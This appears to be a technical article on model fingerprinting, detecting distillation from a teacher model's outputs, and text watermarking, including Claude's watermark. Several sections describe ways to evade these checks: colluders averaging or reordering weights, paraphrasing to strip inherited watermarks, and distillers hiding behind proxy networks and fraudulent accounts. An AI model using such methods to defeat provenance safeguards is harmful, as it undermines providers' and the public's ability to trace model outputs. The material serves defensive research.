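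Gábor Tardos published the best-known codes in 2003. For each position, the provider secretly picks a probability p and gives each recipient a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise. When a combined copy turns up, the provider scores every recipient on the positions where the copy has a 1. At each of these positions, a recipient with a 1 gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and a recipient with a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)) points.

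If p is 0.1, a match adds 3 points to a recipient's score and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. An innocent recipient matches 10% of the time, so their average score is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. The colluders can't keep all their scores that low, because they have to pass on any 1 that they all share. The provider accuses anyone whose score exceeds a threshold.

The code must be long enough to separate the colluders' scores from chance. An earlier code by Boneh and Shaw needed a length that grew with the fourth power of the number of colluders. Tardos reduced this to the square and proved that no code can grow more slowly, as *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019) recounts. His length is

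m = 100c² ⌈ln(1/ε)⌉,

where c is the largest number of colluders the code must withstand, ε is the probability of accusing a given innocent recipient, and the brackets mean rounding up. For three colluders and an error of one in a million, ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8, which rounds up to 14, so m = 100 × 9 × 14 = 12,600 bits.

A 12,600-bit mark would be 450 times as long as a 28-bit mark and about ten times as long as the 1,280 bits that Fernandez and colleagues stored. Their method stores 40 bits per layer, so the model would need 315 layers to hold it.

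Tardos's formula is cautious, however. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, calculated that a code about a fifth as long achieves typical error rates, which would mean roughly 2,500 bits here. *The Blob* gives a still shorter approximate length,

(π²/2) c² ln(U/P),

where U is the number of recipients and P is the probability of accusing anyone innocent. With 1,000 recipients, an error of one in a million for each corresponds to a P of about one in a thousand, and the formula gives 614 bits. Fernandez and colleagues' copies have room for that, but a 28-bit mark is still far too short.

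Planted responses are another way to get a long enough code. Nasery and colleagues consider a host that runs several recipients' copies side by side and compares their answers. The host can return the majority's answer or the minority's, or refuse to answer when they differ. For each copy, the provider randomly chooses which responses to plant from a large pool. When a suspect service gives a planted response, every recipient whose copy contains it gets a point, and the colluders' totals should rise above the others'.

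Against three colluders, each copy needs about 500 planted responses on average, far fewer than the researchers planted in one model. This number grows only with the logarithm of the number of recipients. But the method works only if the host passes on any answer that all its copies give, which is the same kind of assumption Tardos makes.

### Where the assumption may fail

Averaging does not change a weight that is the same in every copy, so the marking assumption is plausible for marks that the provider reads from the weights. The assumption is less certain for marks that the provider reads from the model's answers, because an answer depends on the whole network. Averaging the branches that differ could therefore also disturb a planted response that all the copies share.

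Colluders can also damage the mark without finding it. Fine-tuning or added noise changes weights throughout the model, including those where the copies agree. A longer code can tolerate some of this damage. According to *The Blob*, if a fraction δ of the shared positions becomes unreadable, the code has to be 1/(1 − δ)² times as long. That is 1.56 times as long for a 20% loss and four times as long for a 50% loss.

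Longer codes would not fix Fernandez and colleagues' method, because even a single recipient can erase the whole mark by reordering every layer. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* avoids this weakness by marking the model's behaviour, and assigns its marks using a Tardos-style code. It reports that the marks survive when a limited number of colluders average their copies, with the limit depending on the code's capacity and the number of licensees.

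A provider can also train the marks to survive averaging. *BlackCATT* (2026) studies federated learning, in which several participants train a model together and each receives a copy. Ordinary marks did not reliably identify colluders who averaged their copies or took each layer from a randomly chosen copy. *BlackCATT* simulates random averages during training so that the marks survive them. A participant could still leak a copy from an earlier round, which would have weaker protection but perform less well.

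Fei and colleagues try to make combined copies useless. They add a marked module to an image model, then reorder, rescale and flip the signs of the module's weights differently for each recipient. Each copy works normally, but the modules no longer line up, so averaging the copies ruins the pictures. Averaging two copies of Stable Diffusion v2 raised a standard measure of image error from 23 to 79. *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios* (2025) also reports a sharp loss of quality when two users averaged their weights. Colluders who know how such a scheme works could try to realign the modules before averaging.

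### What a trace proves

A correctly read mark shows which copy leaked, but not who leaked it. By Mensch's account, the leaker in the Miqu case was an employee of the customer company. The model may also have been stolen from the recipient. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* considers attackers who extract a model from a device's memory or compromise a supplier. Whether the recipient is liable then depends on the contract. If the recipient promised only not to share the model, the provider needs evidence that the recipient shared it. If the recipient promised to keep the model secure, showing which copy leaked may be most of what the provider has to prove.

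The provider, or an employee with access to its marking system, could also be the source of the leak, because the provider can recreate any recipient's copy. Publishing a hash of its register before delivering any copies would stop the provider from later assigning a leaked mark to somebody else. It would not rule out a leak from the provider's own computers, so an investigator would also need access logs from both the provider and the recipient.

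## Detecting that a model was trained on another model's outputs

Copying a model's weights also copies its recipient mark, but distillation does not copy the weights. The copier has only the answers of the provider's model (the teacher) and trains another model (the student) on them. For each token in an answer, training raises the probability that the student would choose the same token. With enough answers, the student learns much of the teacher's skill. Its weights need not become more similar to the teacher's, because very different weights can produce the same answers.

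A student model learns more when its training data also includes the teacher's reasoning, the text the teacher generates before its final answer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports an experiment by Claude's developer, Anthropic. Students trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, while those trained with only summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

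Evidence of distillation can come from the student model or from the teacher's access logs. Traces in the student can show that it was trained on the teacher's text, but not who collected that text. Investigators can identify the collector from the logs, which don't record how the text was used afterwards.

### How watermarked text marks a student

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez et al., 2024) calls text "radioactive" if it leaves a detectable trace in any model trained on it. The paper's test requires the teacher to watermark its answers. In the watermark it mainly uses, a secret key and the two preceding tokens select a quarter of the vocabulary as "green", and the teacher picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would.

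Suppose the watermark key makes "reduces" green but not "cuts" after "public transport". The teacher will write "public transport reduces" unusually often, and a student trained on its answers will pick up the same preference. But each pair of tokens has its own unrelated green list, so the student learns preferences only for pairs it has seen in the teacher's text. The student's own writing then contains barely more green tokens than expected by chance, and an ordinary watermark detector usually misses the difference.

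Sander and colleagues look for the watermark's preference for certain tokens where the student is most likely to have learned it. If they have the student's weights, they feed it watermarked text from the teacher and record which token it predicts at each position, rather than having it generate its own text. If they can only query the student, they prompt it with the teacher's instructions and count only the tokens that follow token pairs found in the teacher's watermarked text.

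If the student has never learned from watermarked text, about a quarter of the counted tokens should be green. With 225,000 tokens, the number used in the tests with weight access, that is 56,250, with a standard deviation of

√(225,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 205.

A p-value of 10⁻⁵ requires an excess of about 4.3 standard deviations, or roughly 880 tokens. The test can therefore detect a student whose predictions are 25.4% green instead of 25%.

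This calculation treats every token as a separate draw, so repeated text would distort it. If "the" happens to be green after "one of", a student that writes "one of the" 500 times would get 500 green tokens from one lucky draw. Sander and colleagues therefore count each three-token sequence only once. They also skip a token if the pair before it has already appeared in the text the student is reading, because the student may be copying a phrase, with its green tokens, from a watermarked prompt. In the test with query access, this second rule raised an innocent model's average p-value from below 10⁻³⁰ to 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

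### The watermarked share and the verifier's access

In the main experiment, a Llama 2 chat model generated 100,000 instructions with answers, and Sander and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 1 on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked examples. The table shows the share of watermarked examples at which the test reached each p-value.

| Access to the student | Provider kept the answers it gave the student's maker | Provider cannot tell which answers the maker used |
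|---|---|---|
| Weights | Below 10⁻³⁰ at 1% | Below 10⁻⁵ at 5% |
| Queries only | Below 10⁻¹⁰ at 1% | Below 10⁻⁵ at about 10% |

A provider that suspects a competitor with a hosted service can usually only query the competitor's model, and has no list of the answers that may have been used to train it. Under these conditions, the test took around 10,000 queries.

Good logs would make the test much stronger by letting the provider narrow its search to a few suspicious accounts. With 5% of the training examples watermarked and access to the student's weights, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when only one in a thousand of the provider's stored answers had been used for training, and it fell to 10⁻¹⁶ when one in twenty had.

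Detection also works better when the test text resembles the watermarked text the student was trained on. For a student fine-tuned on watermarked English, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English, but about 0.008 in the language with the weakest result of the four others tested. The provider can test several languages or subjects and combine the p-values.

These shares are of a fine-tuning set of about 14 million tokens. A large laboratory may train on many times more data from many sources, so one teacher's answers could make up a much smaller share.

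### Marks designed to survive distillation

Sander and colleagues tested a watermark that other researchers had designed to recognise a model's text, and the student picked it up as a side effect. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) instead choose the teacher's tokens for their effect on a student. They don't know which model the copier will train, so they use a small model as a stand-in.

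For each possible next token, they estimate how much a small training step on that token would raise the stand-in's total probability of choosing a green token. An exact calculation would be too slow, but an approximation gives a simple rule. If the stand-in gives token t the probability qₜ, and all the green tokens together have probability L, the adjustment is

- qₜ(1 − L) for a green token
- −qₜL for any other token.

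The teacher multiplies these adjustments by a chosen strength and adds them to its own scores before picking a token.

Suppose the stand-in gives four tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first and third are green. Then L is 0.65, and the adjustments are about +0.175, −0.195, +0.053 and −0.033. An ordinary green-list watermark would raise every green token equally, including thousands that make no sense in context. This method barely adjusts tokens to which the stand-in gives very low probabilities, so it should reduce the quality of the text less.

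To test a student, the verifier measures the average probability g that it gives to green tokens over n contexts. Half the vocabulary is green in this scheme, so the p-value is at most

exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²).

With 10,000 contexts and an average of 0.52, this comes to about 0.0003.

The formula needs no control models. Two models trained on similar web pages may well favor the same words, but a model that wasn't trained on the provider's outputs would favor the words selected by a random key only by chance. However, the provider must have fixed the key in advance, for example by publishing its hash. If the provider tried a thousand keys on a student model that was already trained, one of them would probably give a p-value of about 0.001 by luck.

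In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter teacher answered 7,473 school mathematics problems, and students of about 3 billion parameters were trained on its answers. At a setting where both watermarks left the teacher equally accurate, the p-value was 0.09 with the ordinary watermark and 0.01 with the new one. Even so, a test with a threshold of 0.01 would wrongly accuse one innocent model in a hundred. Stronger adjustments give smaller p-values but worse answers. In these tests, the verifier also had the advantage of building its contexts from the prompts the copier had used, which a real provider may not know.

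Few providers would accept worse answers for all their customers. Xu and colleagues expect a provider to mark only suspicious streams of requests, so a student model might train on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers. Both methods weakened as the share of marked answers fell, and neither worked well when that share was very small.

Other marks put the signal in what the text says. PROSE, the planted habit of phrasing conclusions in certain ways, passes to student models that train on answers about the marked subject. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds passages about an invented entity to a copyright holder's text. Anyone can then question a model about the entity, and if it gives the right attributes, it has probably trained on that text. The passages look like ordinary prose, so a filter that searches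 for odd strings of characters should miss them. Models memorized the entity better when the passages were longer, more numerous and more varied in the attributes they described. The method suits publishers better than AI providers, which can hardly put invented facts into answers that customers pay for.

All of these marks must be in place before anyone collects the text. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) criticises this requirement and instead assumes that the owner can write queries relevant to the task the student was trained for. But without a secret key, the verifier again has to show that unrelated models don't behave in the same way.

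### When the student's maker resists

The copier can try to remove the trace by training the student again on text from other sources. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that students that had learned to write watermarked text lost the ability after fine-tuning on normal text. The radioactivity test is more sensitive. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student again on human-written conversations, the average p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. In that experiment, 10% of the original training examples were watermarked and the verifier had the student's weights.

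Attacks aimed at the watermark itself work better. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Pan and colleagues removed inherited watermarks by paraphrasing the training data to target the watermark, or by counteracting the student model's learned bias during generation. The second approach preserved most of what the student had learned. If a company expected to be tested, a negative result is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't train on another model's outputs.

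A copier may also learn from a teacher model without training on its text. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide so that the grades could guide another model's training. A grade contains almost no text, so it can't carry a watermark's preference for green words.

### Evidence in the teacher's logs

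In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary business customer could easily reach. Anthropic says the campaigns stood out because many accounts behaved alike. Hundreds of accounts sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all concentrating on a narrow skill such as coding.

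Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. To work out who was behind the requests, Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity.

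The clues differed from case to case. DeepSeek's accounts had synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its public product plans. MiniMax also moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes campaigns by seven laboratories and gives much larger figures:

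| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
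| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | – | No count |

Anthropic's figure for Alibaba grew more than fivefold from June to September. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported the June figure. The September report says that Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student model learned, because not every exchange became a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for its own research and software. Attributing exchanges to a single company is also difficult, because some accounts in Alibaba's pools carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well.

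Some requests revealed how the answers would be used. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Such requests are better evidence of distillation than high traffic, which could also come from a busy reseller. But logs can't show everything a student model was trained on. SenseTime also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and Anthropic's records would show only the original customers.

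In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut data harvesting by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a 10-fold to 100-fold fall in reasoning tokens. Anthropic can measure only the distillers it recognises, so the estimate may miss those who have learned to look like ordinary customers.

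许 reports that Anthropic's classifier for blocking attempts to extract reasoning has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. At 0.1%, it would wrongly block 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts and said it had given up meaningful revenue, since distillers are paying customers.

### The September 2026 advisory

In September, the FBI and two other US agencies, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, warned of large-scale distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and say that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Anthropic's September list omits StepFun but includes Xiaomi and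 SenseTime, which are not among the agencies' six.

The advisory tells providers to look for subscriptions with far more use than their price suggests, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large business. It also recommends that they compare records with cloud platforms and resellers, because someone copying a model may look harmless to each company if they spread their requests across several.

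The agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers so that the distillers gain less from them. Xu and colleagues' method could mark the same answers. But the advisory says that the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures, so a mark that noticeably lowers quality may not last long.

The advisory contains at least one date error. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek's later updates to R1 and V3 don't explain how it could have used those two models by mid-2025. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI publishes that model's weights and anyone can run it without an account. These problems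 don't clear either company, but they are a reason to want to see the underlying records.

### What outsiders can check

The published accounts give outsiders mostly conclusions and little of the underlying data. Anthropic's February account contains no logs, though the company says it shared technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. Its September report adds daily peaks, numbers of accounts and descriptions of individual campaigns, but outsiders can't recalculate the totals from these. The advisory lists the models and skills involved for DeepSeek and Moonshot but doesn't reproduce the records behind its findings.

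The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its February account uses the campaigns to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. But OpenAI has made a similar accusation. According to Just Security, it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs.

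When TechInformed reported on Anthropic's February accusations, the accused laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had not yet responded publicly or answered requests for comment. This left no public rebuttal to test Anthropic's account against, though their silence is not an admission.

An independent examiner could compare the provider's logs with the accused company's training data. If stored answers from Claude turned up in that data, the examiner would not need to infer distillation from statistics. A provider could also link its logs to the student model without seeing the training data, by giving the suspicious accounts their own watermark key. If the student later favoured the words selected by that key, it almost certainly learned from those accounts' answers, though its maker might have bought those answers from a reseller.

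### Other reasons for a resemblance

Most providers have no such mark to look for, so accusers often point instead to a student model that sounds like its supposed teacher. This is weak evidence because generated text is common on the web, and a developer can collect a lot of it without an account with the teacher's provider. Sander and colleagues mention that generated text can also enter training data accidentally when people hired to write training examples use ChatGPT.

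A model's statement about its own identity is even weaker evidence. DeepSeek's V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT soon after its release in December 2024. Distillation could explain this, but so could training on the many web pages where a chatbot gives that name. To judge how strongly the statement suggests distillation, a verifier would need to know how often models that weren't distilled from ChatGPT make the same mistake. A copier can also delete every mention of the teacher model's name from its answers before training on them, so a model that identifies itself correctly may still have been distilled.

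Sometimes a service's answers match another model's exactly because they come from that model. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. DeepSeek did something similar with requests from users of certain coding tools. A verifier who queried either service at that time might have been comparing Claude with itself. Both companies publish model weights, so a verifier can avoid this mistake by running the model locally. A match with the hosted service alone would show only that the service used Claude, not that anyone trained on its answers.

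### Copyright and contract

Even proof of distillation may not establish copyright infringement. Copyright protects the wording of a text, not the ideas or skills that a reader learns from it, and a student model may never reproduce a whole answer. The teacher model's answers may not have copyright protection at all, since a US appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work must have a human author. Providers also commonly transfer any rights they have in the answers to their customers. Sander and colleagues note, however, that it is unsettled whether a model trained to imitate another is legally a derivative work.

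AI companies that object to others training on their models' outputs are in an awkward position, because they defend their own training on other people's writing. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California held that training Claude on books was fair use, so Anthropic did not need the authors' permission. A company accused of training a model on Claude's answers could make much the same argument. But the judge also held that fair use did not excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated books, so how a company obtains its training text can matter even if training on it is lawful.

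Providers therefore rely mainly on the terms of their contracts and on how the copier got access. Fortune (2026) presents the February dispute as a disagreement over where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models, but complains that the three companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions by using fraudulent accounts. For this claim, the provider has to connect the accounts to the company, but doesn't have to show that it owns the answers or even that a student learned from them, so the logs are more important than any test of the student.

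A contract binds only those who agreed to it. If a laboratory buys transcripts from a vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, it may never have accepted the provider's terms. The provider might have a claim against the vendor, or against the laboratory if it knowingly encouraged the breach, but finding a watermark in the student model would not be enough to establish either claim.

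## Watermarking generated text

Researchers first designed text watermarks to identify a model's answers, but a watermark can also reveal a student model that learned from marked answers. The provider of a hosted model controls how each token is picked, and it can use a secret key at that step to leave a pattern in the choice of words. The pattern remains when someone copies and pastes the text. A verifier can test for it using only the text and the key, without the prompt or the model.

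### Green lists

Sander and colleagues marked a teacher's answers using green lists, which come from a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. In the method's basic form, the list depends only on the key and the one preceding token, and contains a share γ of the vocabulary. The software favours the green tokens by adding a fixed amount to their raw scores before converting the scores into probabilities.

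Suppose the green tokens together have a 25% chance of being chosen and the software adds 2 to each of their scores. This multiplies their weight by e², or about 7.4, so their chance rises to 71%.

The detector rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. If G of a text's T tokens are green, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The score z is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds the number expected by chance. With 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, a text written without the key should have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If 80 are green, z is 30/6.1, or about 4.9.

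Under a normal approximation, that corresponds to a p-value of about 0.5 in a million. The exact binomial calculation gives about 2 in a million. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact calculation when testing this method.

Shorter texts give much weaker evidence. If 40% of the tokens in a 50-token text are green, there are 20 green tokens instead of the expected 12.5, and z is only 2.4.

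Green lists also change the model's probabilities, which can cause errors where only one token is right. If the right token has a 99% chance but is not green, and the other 1% is spread over green tokens, adding 2 to the green tokens' scores raises the chance of an error from 1% to about 7%. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes experiments by Lee and colleagues in which marking every token made generated programs fail more of their tests. Marking only the tokens where the model had a real choice largely solved the problem.

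### Changing only the source of randomness

In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson recalls devising a different method at OpenAI in autumn 2022, which he believes was the first watermark proposed for a language model. The method leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and replaces the random numbers used to choose between tokens.

The key and the preceding tokens determine a seemingly random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for every token i in the vocabulary. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, the software picks the token with the largest value of

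uᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and the key gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.7. The software calculates 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.32 for "overcast" and 0.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.41 for "grey", and writes "grey" because its value is higher. After other words, the numbers would be different, and the software might choose "overcast".

Over many contexts, each token wins as often as the model intended. Token i's value is below x with probability x^pᵢ, and the values of all the other tokens are below x with probability x^(1−pᵢ). The chance that token i wins is therefore

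∫₀¹ x^(1−pᵢ) · pᵢx^(pᵢ−1) dx = ∫₀¹ pᵢ dx = pᵢ.

The winning tokens tend to have high values of u, so the detector recomputes u for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − u). In text written without the key, each token contributes 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. In marked text, a token that the model gave a probability of ½ contributes 1.5 on average, and one with a probability of ¼ contributes about 2.08. A token with a probability of 1 contributes 1 on average, the same as in unmarked text, because the key could not affect the choice.

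If each of the 200 tokens in a text were an even choice between two words, the total would be about 300 instead of 200. The standard deviation is √200, or about 14, so the excess would be seven standard deviations. Real text contains many tokens to which the model assigned a probability near 1, so the excess is smaller.

### The SynthID-Text tournament

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's text watermarking method. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, and the same token can come up more than once. It then uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a "g-value" for each candidate. The candidates go through a knockout tournament, in which the higher g-value wins each match and ties are settled at random.

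In the simplest case, there are two candidates and g is either 0 or 1. If "overcast" has a probability of 60% and "grey" has 40%, both candidates are "overcast" in 36% of draws and both are "grey" in 16%. The g-values can affect the result only in the remaining 48%, where there is one of each.

| g of "overcast" | g of "grey" | "Overcast" wins | "Grey" wins | Winner has g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
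| 0 | 0 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 36% | 64% | 64% |
| 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | | 60% | 40% | 62% |

The four combinations are equally likely, so on average each word keeps its original chance. But 62% of winners have a g-value of 1, compared with 50% of words in text written without the key. If the two words had probabilities of 99% and 1%, the figure would be only 50.5%.

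Adding rounds to the tournament strengthens the signal. With two rounds, four candidates are compared in two pairs, and the two winners are then compared using new g-values. The simplest detector averages the g-values of all the tokens in a text.

### One response and many

Researchers call a watermark "distortion-free" if each response, taken by itself, has the same probability as it would without the watermark. Aaronson's method has this property, and so does SynthID-Text in its standard setting. SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting that changes the probabilities.

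The guarantee holds on average over the possible keys, but a provider normally uses one key for a long time. With one key, the same preceding words always select the same row of the table. If that row favours "grey", everyone whose text reaches those words is more likely to get "grey" next. In Aaronson's method, the same preceding words and the same probabilities always lead to the same token.

Watermarking can make responses to the same prompt more alike, though nobody could notice this from one response. Someone who asks for a slogan in twenty separate chats may get less variety. Providers can reduce the effect by varying the random seed. Dao and colleagues describe TextSeal, a method that switches at random between two keys.

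Christ, Gunn and Zamir's *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* gives a stronger guarantee. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly tell marked responses from unmarked ones, however many they collect. Detection still requires a continuous stretch of text with enough entropy, and entropy grows roughly in proportion to the text's length.

### Tests of quality

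Google compared nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses from live traffic in its Gemini chatbot. Dathathri and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a separate study, human raters who compared responses side by side also saw no difference in quality.

Few users rate answers, so the live test probably used far fewer than 20 million ratings. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google ran the test alone, published only overall results, and used the distortion-free setting, which is designed to leave quality unchanged.

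Nemecek and colleagues ran their own tests in September 2026 with the public SynthID-Text software and two open-weight models. Each model answered 500 questions three times: with the watermark, without it from the same random seed, and without it from a new seed. The third set showed how much two ordinary runs differ. The models also wrote ten solutions to each of 364 programming problems under the same three conditions.

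| Measurement | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in prose perplexity with the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in prose perplexity with a new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Preference for marked prose (50% means no preference) | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Marked programs that passed their tests | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Unmarked programs that passed | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
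| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| AUC for prose (0.5 is chance) | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| AUC for code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The detection rates are at a false-positive rate of 1%. On prose, the watermark affected preference judgments no more than a new random seed did, though a language model made those judgments, not people. On code, Gemma did as well with the watermark as without it, while Llama lost 3.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for Llama's loss extends slightly past the five-point limit set in advance, so the true loss could exceed that limit.

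The watermark was almost undetectable in code. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without it. The programs were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens.

Aaronson expects most code to leave plenty of room for a watermark, since a programmer can choose variable names and spacing, or write b+a instead of a+b. The benchmark results don't rule this out for long files. Nemecek and colleagues also detected watermarks with the simple average of g-values, and the trained detector that comes with SynthID-Text might have found more.

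### False alarms with a fixed key

The p-values for all three methods hold only on average over random keys. The false positive rate for a provider's actual key may be higher. For example, if the key puts "the" on the green list after "of", every "of the" in human writing adds a green token.

Dao and colleagues measured this with 1,000 keys for each method and 10,000 human-written or otherwise unmarked texts from each source. With the detectors set to a false-positive rate of 1%, the green-list method and Aaronson's stayed below that rate on average across keys, but with about one key in ten they wrongly flagged more than 1.5% of ordinary web text. SynthID-Text's simple detector had fewer bad keys. It uses the four preceding tokens instead of one, and any given run of four tokens seldom recurs, but changing one word also disturbs the signal in the next four.

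The trained SynthID-Text detector has a more serious problem. Its scores follow no known formula, so the provider has to set the threshold using a sample of unmarked text. When Dao and colleagues used web pages as the sample, the detector was accurate on other web pages but wrongly flagged more than a third of unmarked Python code. They suspect that Google uses a version of this detector but could not confirm this.

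For methods with a calculable p-value, they recommend a stricter threshold, which sets the average false-positive rate over all keys at 0.0025%. At most 0.5% of keys can then have a rate above 0.5%, because a larger share would raise the average. With this threshold, no key in their tests had a false-positive rate above 1.5%. Detection of green-list marks in 1,000-token texts fell only from 99.8% to 99.3%. The text with 80 green tokens out of 200 would still count as marked.

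### The watermark in Claude

Anthropic disclosed in a help article on 10 August 2026 that it would watermark Claude's text, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), published four days later, describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text. The company introduced the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, but applies it worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit watermarking by region. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text* notes that the text carries no visible label and that users cannot turn the watermark off.

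At first the watermark covered only models launched on or after 2 August. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models, from Claude Fable 5.2 back to Claude Opus 3. The watermark is used in Claude's own apps and the developer API, and for most of the listed models it is also used on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Six of the older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses tokens.

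A detected mark means that Claude probably processed the text, but it doesn't show who wrote the original. If a person writes an essay in French and has Claude translate it into English, the translation carries the mark because Claude chose every English word. Anthropic says the detector cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. A missing mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The text may have come from another company's model or an unmarked version of Claude, or someone may have reworded it.

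Short texts offer too few word choices for a watermark to be detected reliably. Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* gives a short weather report in which seven words have an equally good alternative, such as "quiet" or "still", allowing 128 versions. With Aaronson's method, seven even choices would add about 3.5 to the detector's total. For a report of around 40 tokens, that total has a standard deviation of about 6.3, so the increase would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

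Factual text offers few choices of words, even when it is long. For example, only "*Mathematica*" fits after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called *Principia*". Anthropic says it does not apply the watermark where an exact word or symbol is required, as in much computer code, though comments within the code can contain it.

Proofreading also leaves little signal, because almost all the words are still the author's. Suppose Claude corrects 20 tokens in a 1,000-token essay using a green-list watermark, and 15 of the 20 are green instead of the 5 expected without a watermark. The essay would then have about 260 green tokens instead of the expected 250, which gives a z-score of only 0.7.

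### Objections and replies

Some users cancelled their subscriptions. A tool advertised as removing the watermark collected more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Nemecek and colleagues found the same few objections repeated in online discussions.

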